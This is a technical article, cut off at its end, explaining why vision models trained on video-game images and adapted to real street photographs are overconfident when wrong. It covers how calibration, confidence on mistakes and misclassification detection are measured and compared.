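# Why models trained on simulated images are overconfident on real images, and how to correct it

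## Simulated training images, adaptation to real images, and confidence scores

Vision models learn from labelled images, but for many tasks it is too expensive to have people label enough of them. Developers therefore use simulators and video games, which produce large numbers of labelled images cheaply. The model then has to work on real photographs, which differ from rendered images in texture, lighting and sensor noise. This difference is called the simulation-to-real shift. Developers usually address it with unsupervised domain adaptation (adaptation for short), in which they train the model on labelled simulated images (the source) and unlabelled real images (the target). Adapted models are far more accurate on real images than unadapted ones, but their confidence, which is the highest probability they assign to any class, is often very high when the prediction is wrong.

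*AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes errors made by models adapted from video-game images to photographs of European streets. The models labeled some patches of sidewalk as road and some patches of fence as wall, both with very high confidence. A driving system that treats road as drivable could not tell from such a score that a patch of sidewalk might be mislabeled.

### The cost of labels and the two standard tests

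The task in that example is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. To make training data for it by hand, an annotator has to outline every object in the image. One frame of Cityscapes, the standard set of real street photographs, can take about 90 minutes, a figure that *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) also gives. At that rate, 5,000 images take 7,500 hours. Difficult scenes take longer. For the driving dataset *MUSES* (2024), annotators and checkers spent 11,827 hours on 2,500 images, from 3 hours for an easy one to 8 hours 40 minutes for the hardest.

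*Playing for Data* (2016), which introduced the video game images that researchers now call GTAV, reports an average labelling time of 7 seconds per image, 771 times faster than for Cityscapes. Labelling all 24,966 images took about 49 hours. The game reuses shapes and surface textures, so once an annotator has labelled a piece of pavement, software can apply the label to other images in which the same piece appears. Other simulators output the labels automatically, and they can stage events that a camera car might hardly ever encounter. According to *CoPT* (2025), companies commonly build their own synthetic datasets.

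Two pairs of datasets recur throughout the literature. GTAV to Cityscapes tests segmentation. Its source is the game images, with a label on every pixel, and its target is Cityscapes, which has 5,000 photographs from 50 cities in and around Germany, labelled with the same 19 classes. Adaptation methods train on 2,975 of these photographs without their labels, and researchers score the result on another 500. VisDA tests object recognition, with one label per image. It has about 152,000 simulated images and 55,000 real ones in 12 classes, and the adapted model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use as a baseline already reaches a mean accuracy of 92.5 per cent on it. In both tests, researchers withhold the real images' labels during training and use them only for scoring. Without them, researchers couldn't measure how confident a model was in its mistakes.

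Segmentation models are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the score is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the mean of these scores over all classes, in per cent. Suppose a photograph has 100 sidewalk pixels, and the model labels 70 of them sidewalk and 30 road. It also labels 10 road pixels as sidewalk. The sidewalk score is then 70 divided by 110, or 64 per cent. The same errors lower the road score much less, because road covers many more pixels, so the two scores can be very different. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) reports that an adaptation method from 2019 scores 89.4 on road and 33.1 on sidewalk, while the paper's own model scores 98.1 and 83.1.

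### How much accuracy the shift costs

On GTAV to Cityscapes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues quote 53.0 mIoU for a network trained only on the game images and about 81 for an equivalent network trained on labelled real images. Adaptation raises the score from 53.0 to 75.6. The adaptation method combines HRDA (2022), which trains the network on its own labels for the real images at high resolution, with MIC (2023), which hides patches of a real image and trains the network to give the same labels as before. The field has moved since, mainly because researchers now start from vision foundation models such as DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on huge, varied image collections. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) and *TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) each report results for one such network under all three conditions: training on simulated images alone, adaptation, and training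 on labelled real images.

| mIoU on Cityscapes | Game images only | Adapted, no real labels | Real labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 53.0 | 75.6 | about 81 |
| Englert and Dubbelman | 71.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 69.8 | 77.1 | 82.5 |

The gap from training on game images alone has fallen by more than half, from 28 points to about 13. The gap that remains after adaptation is a little over five points in every row. The networks differ from row to row, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, pretraining now seems to close part of the gap that adaptation used to close, while leaving the hardest part unchanged. Some of that remaining gap may come from the labels. Englert and Dubbelman found predictions that looked more accurate than the human annotation. They also trained a model on several other labelled real datasets, and it did much worse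 on Cityscapes than a model trained on Cityscapes itself, which suggests that annotators of different datasets follow different conventions. A confident prediction scored as a mistake on this test can therefore occasionally be a disagreement with the annotator.

The 79.8 in the table appears to be the best result from 2025 or 2026 that uses GTAV as its only labelled data and Cityscapes as its only unlabelled data. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reaches 78.2. With the older type of network from the 2023 experiments, Cheon and colleagues reach 77.4, and *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) reaches 77.5 by adding an auxiliary training task to MIC. Methods that use no Cityscapes images score lower, with 71.9 for Wei and colleagues and 71.3 for *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Even these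 methods don't rely purely on simulated images, since their pretraining used many real photographs.

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, found that adaptation always improved on simulated-only training, but that the gain shrank from 8 points to 2 when the synthetic data were stronger. Adding a few real labels helps more. With a sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels, their adapted model reached 85 mIoU, matching a model that had all of them. Yan and colleagues reached 80.6 with 46 labelled images, which take about 70 hours to annotate. A team that can label 46 images can also set a few aside to check confidence directly. The rule that no real labels may be used is partly a convention of how adaptation is tested.

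### From logits to a confidence score

For each pixel, or for each image in VisDA, the last layer of the network produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. For class *k* with logit *z*,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

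Take a pixel with three possible classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| Sidewalk | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
| Building | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

The prediction is road and the confidence is 0.936. This procedure doesn't use any record of how often past predictions were right. The three numbers are probabilities in the sense that they are positive and add up to one, but we have to test the model to find out whether its predictions at 0.936 confidence are right 93.6 per cent of the time.

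Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is 0.07 if the pixel is road and 3.07 if it is sidewalk. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probability minus the label. For a sidewalk pixel, that gives 0.936 for road and 0.047 − 1 = −0.953 for sidewalk. A training step goes against the gradient, so it lowers the road logit and raises the sidewalk logit. For a road pixel, the gradient on the road logit is only −0.064, but training still raises that logit even though the prediction is already right. The gradient never quite reaches zero because softmax never quite reaches 1, so training keeps raising the logit.

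Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.997. If road is correct, the loss falls from 0.07 to 0.003; if sidewalk is correct, it rises from 3.07 to about 6. Doubling therefore lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about 2 in 100 such pixels are really sidewalk. This condition is easy to meet on simulated images, because a large network can fit their labels closely. It may fail badly on real images, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't reflect this because it is computed without labels for those images.

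### What adaptation adds

Adaptation adds a weighted term to the loss. This term is computed from the unlabelled real images and usually the simulated ones too, and its form depends on the method. Entropy minimisation favours probabilities that concentrate on one class, while adversarial training pushes the network towards internal features that a second network cannot use to tell simulated images from real ones. The adapted scores in the first table all come from training with pseudo-labels, which are classes that the model assigns to real images and then trains on.

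The basic method, which Englert and colleagues describe, starts by training a model on the simulated images. The frozen model then predicts the most probable class at every pixel of the real images. A new model trains on both sets, using the true labels for the simulated images and these predictions as labels for the real ones. The new model learns the errors in the predicted labels, so current methods update those labels during training. The updated labels come from a "teacher" network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the weights of the network being trained.

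Current methods also filter pseudo-labels by confidence. Cheon and colleagues write that most methods train only on those whose softmax confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Cheon and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Englert and Dubbelman all set the threshold at 0.968. But Yan and colleagues keep every pixel of a real image and weight them all by the share of pixels above the threshold, so an image with 70 per cent of its pixels above 0.968 gets a weight of 0.7.

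In the worked example, doubling the logits moves the pixel above this threshold. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the pixel has a confidence of 0.936, and a pixel-by-pixel filter drops it. With the logits doubled, the predicted class is the same, but the confidence rises to 0.997 and the filter keeps the pixel. If the pixel is really sidewalk, the model now trains on a wrong label as though it were correct.

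### Who relies on the score

A training pipeline of this kind acts on confidence scores millions of times without a person checking them, but the scores are also used outside training. A driver-assistance system may brake, or hand control back to the driver, depending on whether the score for "pedestrian" exceeds a threshold. A person supervising several robots cannot watch every camera and relies on low scores to know where to look. Li and colleagues argue that in driving and medical diagnosis, a reliable estimate of uncertainty is often as critical as accuracy.

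Confidence can also help decide which real images to label. Yan and colleagues choose images partly by how confidently a model finds rare classes in them. When they adapted a model from ordinary street photographs to fog, rain, snow and night, with 25 images to label, leaving confidence out of the ranking lowered the final score from 77.7 to 76.8 mIoU. This drop is modest, but larger than the variation of about 0.3 points between random choices of images. Confidence therefore carries usable information under a shift in appearance, at least between real datasets.

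All these uses need wrong predictions to have visibly lower confidence. The conference slides for *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compare three models' accuracy on Cityscapes with the mean confidence of their mistakes. mIoU rose from 53.0 with simulated-only training to 65.7 with a weaker adaptation method and 75.6 with a stronger one, but the mean confidence of the mistakes also rose, from 73.5 to 83.0 to 89.7 per cent. With a mean of 89.7 per cent, at least half of the mistakes must have a confidence above 79 per cent, so a supervisor's alarm that goes off below that level would miss them.

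## What calibration and overconfidence mean and how they are measured

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its confidence equals the share of its predictions that are right. Of all the pixels it labels with a confidence of 0.8, it should get 80 per cent right. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, write the condition as

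$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for all } c \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition applies to groups of predictions, so a single prediction can't show whether a model is calibrated. It doesn't require accuracy either. If 30 per cent of the pixels in a set of photographs are road, a model that labels every pixel road with a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and useless.

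Li and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which the probability of each class equals the true probability of that class given the image. This condition is not equivalent to the first, although they treat it as such. For example, a model that gives every class its overall frequency at every pixel has probabilities that are correct on average for each class. It fails the stricter condition because it gives the same probabilities to a pixel in the middle of the road and a pixel in the sky.

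### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. The table gives made-up results for 1,000 pixels, where all pixels in a bin have the same confidence.

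| Confidence | Pixels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | 700 | 658 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

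Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number. For the table, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.056, or 5.6 per cent. (The formula in *AUGCAL* adds up the confidences in a bin without dividing by the number of predictions. This is probably a misprint, since the ECE values in the paper are of a normal size.)

ECE uses absolute gaps, so a high ECE doesn't by itself show that a model is overconfident rather than underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) proposes a signed version that keeps the direction of each gap and simplifies to mean confidence minus accuracy. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, an image classifier called ConvMixer had an ECE of 17.4 per cent and was mainly underconfident.

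### Two scores that need no bins

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, computed on test data. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, summed over classes:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

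In the first formula, $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of pixel $i$. In the second, $y_{i,k}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both.

In the earlier example of a sidewalk pixel labelled road, doubling the logits roughly doubled the NLL but raised the Brier score only from 1.79 to 1.99, because the Brier score can't exceed 2. A few extremely confident mistakes can therefore dominate the NLL of a whole test set, but not its Brier score.

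NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. For example, the model that labels everything road has an ECE of zero but a poor NLL and Brier score. Wang, Long and colleagues nevertheless prefer ECE, because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy and responds weakly to the probabilities of rare events, and NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities. They also point out that temperature scaling, the correction they use, never changes the predicted class. Accuracy therefore stays fixed, and any fall in ECE must come from the confidence scores. This argument doesn't apply to methods that retrain the model, where ECE can fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes.

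### Confidence on mistakes

Overconfidence on mistakes (OC) is the mean confidence of the wrong predictions. If $W$ is the set of wrong predictions,

$$\mathrm{OC} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i \in W} \hat{p}_i$$

Of the 172 wrong predictions in the table above, 50 have a confidence of 0.55, 80 have a confidence of 0.75 and 42 have a confidence of 0.97. The OC is 0.746, although the ECE is only 0.056.

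IC-ECE is the ECE formula applied to the wrong predictions alone. Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, introduced this separation for segmentation, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues adopted it. Among wrong predictions, the accuracy of every bin is zero, so the gap in each bin is just its mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{IC\text{-}ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|W_m|}{|W|} \left| 0 - \mathrm{conf}(W_m) \right| = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i \in W} \hat{p}_i = \mathrm{OC}$$

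Here $W_m$ is the set of wrong predictions in bin $m$. On a single pool of predictions, the two measures are therefore identical, whatever the number of bins. Yet Chattopadhyay and colleagues report different values for them, in per cent:

| Test and adapted model | IC-ECE | OC |
|---|---|---|
| GTAV to Cityscapes, entropy minimisation | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| GTAV to Cityscapes, pseudo-labels | 81.9 | 89.7 |
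| VisDA, transformer network | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| VisDA, convolutional network | 85.1 | 82.8 |

For segmentation, the paper computes ECE "and other associated metrics" for each image and then averages over images. If it computed both IC-ECE and OC this way, they would be equal on every image, and so would their averages. The standard errors in the first row, 0.26 for IC-ECE and 0.55 for OC, also suggest that the two measures differ on individual images. On VisDA each image has only one prediction, so averaging over images can't explain the gap between the measures. Averaging one measure over classes and the other over all mistakes could produce the gap, but the paper gives no separate rule for OC, so the cause is unknown.

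This discrepancy affects the results. Adding the proposed remedy to the model in the first row lowered IC-ECE by 4.8 points but lowered OC by only 0.03, far less than its standard error. Until the discrepancy is resolved, OC and IC-ECE values should each be compared only with values of the same measure.

### How ECE can fall while mistakes become more confident

Consider two models that choose between two classes. Model A is right 70 per cent of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong. Model B is right 90 per cent of the time, with confidences of 0.97 and 0.9. If right and wrong predictions fall into separate bins, the calibration errors are

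$$\mathrm{ECE}_A = 0.7 \times |1 - 0.9| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.7| = 0.07 + 0.21 = 0.28$$

$$\mathrm{ECE}_B = 0.9 \times |1 - 0.97| + 0.1 \times |0 - 0.9| = 0.027 + 0.09 = 0.117$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.117 |
| NLL | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| OC | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model B is better on every measure except OC. ECE multiplies the confidence of the mistakes by their share of all predictions, and that share is three times smaller for model B. OC ignores how many mistakes there are. "Better calibrated" and "less overconfident when wrong" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. (Neither measure shows how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, which is the subject of the next section.)

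The same pattern appears in real models. On GTAV to Cityscapes, the pseudo-label model of Chattopadhyay and colleagues has a lower ECE than the entropy-minimisation model (2.9 per cent against 5.3 per cent), but the pseudo-label model's mistakes are more confident by both IC-ECE and OC.

A low OC isn't sufficient either, since a model can get one by lowering its confidence on every prediction, including the correct ones. OC also can't reach zero, because the highest of 19 probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/19, or about 5 per cent. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident mistakes. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and half at 0.65, and is right 95 and 65 per cent of the time, respectively. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its ECE is zero, but its OC is 0.69. If it instead made every prediction at 0.8, its accuracy and ECE would be the same, but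 its OC would be 0.8.

This weakens a conclusion that Wang, Gong and Wang draw from two segmentation models. They computed ECE separately for right and wrong predictions, found it much higher for the wrong ones, and concluded that mistakes contribute more to miscalibration. But the perfectly calibrated model with confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 gives the same pattern, with 0.69 for its wrong predictions and 0.17 for its right ones. Wrong predictions are a fifth of the total, so the excess confidence on them balances the missing confidence on right ones (0.2 × 0.69 equals 0.8 × 0.17, apart from rounding), as it must in any perfectly calibrated model. A high ECE on wrong predictions (IC-ECE) therefore shows that the model is confident when it is wrong, which matters in its own right, but it doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated.

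### Bins, images and classes

The same predictions can give very different ECE values depending on choices such as the number of bins. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, which puts model B's confidences of 0.9 and 0.97 into separate bins. With ten bins, both fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, which has a mean confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.9. Model B's ECE then drops from 0.117 to 0.063, because underconfidence on the correct predictions in that bin partly offsets overconfidence on the wrong ones. Model A's ECE remains 0.28.

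In segmentation, ECE can be computed over the pooled pixels of all images, or for each image and then averaged. Wang, Gong and Wang average over images, partly because segmentation researchers commonly use image-level measures. Suppose that, at the same confidence, a model is 5 points overconfident on an image of a sunny street and 5 points underconfident on an equally large image of a shaded one. Pooling the pixels gives an ECE of zero, while averaging over the images gives 5 per cent. For images of equal size, the average over images is never lower than the pooled value.

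OC averaged over images can be higher or lower than pooled OC. If one image has 1,000 wrong pixels at a confidence of 0.9 and another has 100,000 at 0.7, the average over images is 0.8, but the pooled OC is 0.70 because almost all the wrong pixels are in the second image.

A third choice is whether to weight pixels or classes equally. Suppose 90 per cent of pixels are road, with an ECE of 1 per cent, and 10 per cent are traffic signs, with an ECE of 20 per cent. If the model is overconfident on both classes in every bin, the ECE over all pixels is 2.9 per cent. The average of the two class ECEs is 10.5 per cent.

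Different ways of averaging ECE probably explain most of a large disagreement in the literature. For a model adapted from GTAV to Cityscapes with HRDA and MIC, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an ECE of 2.86 per cent at 75.6 mIoU. Li and colleagues report 10.42 per cent for a MIC model with the same type of backbone and 75.5 mIoU. Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over images, counting all pixels in an image equally. Li and colleagues compute ECE for each class and then average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as road.

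The other known differences can't easily account for the gap. Averaging over images can only raise ECE relative to pooling, so it doesn't explain why the first figure is lower. Li and colleagues randomly sample 10,000 pixels per image, but this still gives 5 million pixels over 500 test images. The models come from separate training runs, and the number of bins may differ. Neither paper computes both versions of ECE for one model, which would test the explanation directly.

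Ao and colleagues compared pooled and class-by-class ECE on the same predictions. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the pooled figure was 2.2 per cent and the class-by-class figure 13.4 per cent. The classes are the same size, so unequal weighting can't explain the difference. Part of the increase comes from splitting the images by their true class, which isn't available to the model when it predicts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model labels 100 pixels road with a confidence of 0.8, and 20 of them are really sidewalk. Grouping by true class puts those 20 pixels under sidewalk, where their confidence is 0.8 but their accuracy is zero, a gap of 80 points. Li and colleagues' formula doesn't show whether they group pixels by true or predicted class. If they group by true class, some of their 10.42 per cent comes from confusion between classes and would remain even if the model were perfectly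 calibrated.

### Estimation bias and its remedies

Splitting data into small groups also inflates ECE through chance. If a model's true accuracy in a bin is $a$ and the bin has $n$ independent predictions, the measured accuracy will miss $a$ by about

$$0.8 \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

on average. ECE counts every miss as a positive gap, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8, a bin of 50 predictions has an average gap of about 4.5 points, and a bin of 10 has a gap of about 10 points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so once researchers spread these over several bins, chance alone may account for much of a class-by-class ECE of 13.4 per cent. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, and there Ao and colleagues measured 11.3 per cent both ways for one network.

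The number of bins is therefore a compromise. Wide bins bias ECE downwards because errors within them can cancel out, while narrow bins bias it upwards because they contain few predictions. ECE values from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers use similar bins and amounts of data.

One remedy is to choose bin edges so that every bin contains the same number of predictions. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, uses this measure, adaptive ECE, both to fit corrections and to evaluate them:

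$$\mathrm{adaECE} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Penso's reason for equal-count bins is that a well-trained model makes most of its predictions at high confidence, so equal-width bins leave the low end almost empty. Equal-count bins divide the crowded high end more finely. For model B, ten equal-count bins put the wrong predictions in one bin and the right ones in the other nine, and they recover the ECE of 0.117 that ten equal-width bins reduced to 0.063. They also avoid bins with only a handful of predictions, which reduces the upward bias in ECE but doesn't remove it, because ECE still uses the absolute gap in each bin.

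Researchers can also estimate the upward bias in ECE by simulation. They randomly mark each prediction right or wrong, with the probability of right equal to the model's confidence, and compute ECE on the simulated outcomes. Repeating this many times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get by chance. If the measured ECE is no higher than that, it isn't evidence of miscalibration. Reporting NLL or the Brier score as well gives a comparison that doesn't depend on bins.

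The weakness of this simulation for segmentation is that it treats each pixel as an independent observation. A model that mistakes a strip of sidewalk for road gets thousands of neighbouring pixels wrong for the same reason, so two million pixels from one photograph contain far fewer than two million independent pieces of evidence. Variation between whole images is a better guide to the uncertainty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use it to calculate their standard errors, including plus or minus 0.10 for the 2.86 per cent ECE.

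## How detecting wrong predictions differs from calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy on average. Misclassification detection uses confidence to pick out wrong predictions, so it requires them to have lower confidence than right ones. A model can be perfect at one and useless at the other. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time. The first reports a confidence of 0.8 for every prediction, so it is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell wrong predictions from right ones. The second reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, which separates the two perfectly but makes it overconfident.

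| | Constant model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (15 equal bins) | 0 | 0.182 |
| OC | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mistakes found by checking the least confident fifth | a fifth, by luck | all |

With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains all the two-level model's predictions. Their mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.982 and their accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.182.

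A proper scoring rule can also rank the model that is worse at detecting wrong predictions higher. One such rule averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The constant model scores 0.16 and the two-level model 0.181, so the constant model looks slightly better. But anyone with a few labelled images could repair the two-level model by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0. No such replacement can help the constant model, because its confidences contain no information about which predictions are wrong.

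### The rejection curve and PRR

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which Chattopadhyay and colleagues use to evaluate ranking, comes from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019). Suppose a person replaces a model's least confident predictions with the right labels. The rejection curve plots the remaining error rate over all predictions against the share replaced.

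In this example, a model makes ten predictions with confidences of 0.52, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, and the first and fourth are wrong. The table compares three orders for handing them over: by confidence, at random (on average), and with both mistakes first.

| Handed over | Error, by confidence | Error, random order | Error, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
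| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to join the points with straight lines and measure the area under each curve. For the order by confidence, the area is 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.04. The random curve is a triangle with an area of 0.10, and the perfect curve is a smaller triangle with an area of 0.02. PRR is the share of the possible improvement over random order that the model achieves:

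$$\mathrm{PRR} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{confidence}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{perfect}}} = 100 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.10 - 0.02} = 75$$

The two-level model has a PRR of 100, and the constant model has a PRR of 0. A negative PRR means that wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

PRR depends only on how predictions rank by confidence, so it can improve even as the model's confidence in its wrong predictions rises. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from two adapted segmentation models. The one trained with pseudo-labels has the higher OC but also the higher PRR (68.9 against 45.9).

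### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

A more common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The two wrong and eight correct predictions form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. In two of these pairs, the wrong prediction has higher confidence, at 0.70, than the correct one, at 0.61 or 0.66. The correct prediction has higher confidence in the other 14, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5 per cent.

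AUROC and PRR contain the same information. Each pair in the wrong order delays the removal of a mistake by one step, which adds 0.01 to the area under the rejection curve. Random order gets half of the 16 pairs wrong, so it adds 0.08 to the perfect area of 0.02, while the order by confidence adds 0.02. The same argument works for any number of predictions and gives

$$\mathrm{PRR} = 100 \times (2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1)$$

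with AUROC as a fraction. A PRR of 68.9 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 84 per cent, and a paper that reports both has reported one result twice.

The risk-coverage curve describes a system that gives no answer when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of predictions it keeps, and risk is the error rate among those. The area under this curve (AURC) is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the example, the risk is zero when the system keeps six or fewer predictions. It is 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10 when the system keeps seven, eight, nine and ten, so the AURC is 0.058.

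A model that makes fewer mistakes gets a lower AURC even if it ranks its predictions no better. Researchers therefore often subtract the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy, which is 0.031 here, and call the remainder excess AURC (E-AURC). This only partly removes the effect of accuracy. A model that ranks its predictions at random has an E-AURC of about 0.058 at 94 per cent accuracy but 0.230 at 73 per cent.

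The last score, FPR95, is the share of wrong predictions that a system accepts when the threshold is low enough to accept 95 per cent of the right ones.

### Calibration methods that made mistakes harder to find

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular calibration methods help with ranking. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and repeated each experiment three times. They also trained a network on ImageNet.

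Five of the methods change the training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. CS-KD penalises differences between the predictions for images of the same class, and an L1 penalty discourages large logits. The table gives results for ResNet110, one of the networks. FPR95 and AUROC are in per cent and AURC is in thousandths.

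| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| Mixup | 86.9 | 15.1 | 41.2 | 84.0 |
| Label smoothing | 81.9 | 24.5 | 44.8 | 82.9 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 | 10.7 | 45.9 | 84.2 |
| CS-KD | 85.9 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 84.0 |
| L1 penalty | 87.2 | 14.2 | 45.7 | 82.7 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered this network's ECE from 4.14 to 2.97 per cent, so it improved calibration while making the ranking worse. Label smoothing did the most damage: its fall in AUROC is equivalent to a fall in PRR from 82 to 64. The other three types of network gave similar results, and so did ImageNet. (The paper's text describes the rises in AURC as percentages, but its table gives them in thousandths.)

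Focal loss, however, cut the ECE to 1.60 per cent and left AUROC on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. FPR95 fell slightly under mixup and hardly changed under label smoothing, even though label smoothing lowered AUROC by nearly 9 points. On the ROC curve, thresholds more lenient than the FPR95 threshold can account for at most 3 of those points. The rest must come from stricter thresholds, so label smoothing left more mistakes among the confident predictions. A supervisor who checks every prediction below a lenient threshold would notice little difference, but a system that acts only on its most confident predictions would make more errors.

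Part of the fall in AUROC under mixup may be harmless, because a method that corrects easily spotted mistakes leaves ones that are harder to spot on average. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer follow-up, reports that mixup raised a wide network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9 to 96.7 per cent while its AUROC fell from 93.1 to 90.8. This can't explain why label smoothing lowered the same network's AUROC to 83.6, because the accuracy stayed at 95.9 per cent.

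The follow-up also tested methods for recognising objects from unknown classes, which could be applied to real images that look unlike the simulated ones. Most of these methods were worse than plain confidence at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, one of them, ODIN, had an AUROC of 79.5 per cent, against 90.1 per cent for plain confidence. These methods are designed to detect images far from all the training data, but many misclassified images lie on the border between two known classes.

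### Why temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, *T*. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but can change how predictions rank by confidence. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, scaling with *T* fitted on held-out images lowered AUROC by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Even when they chose the best *T* using the test labels, AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points.

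With two classes, the order can't change, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by *T* keeps the gaps in the same order. With more classes, confidence depends on several gaps:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

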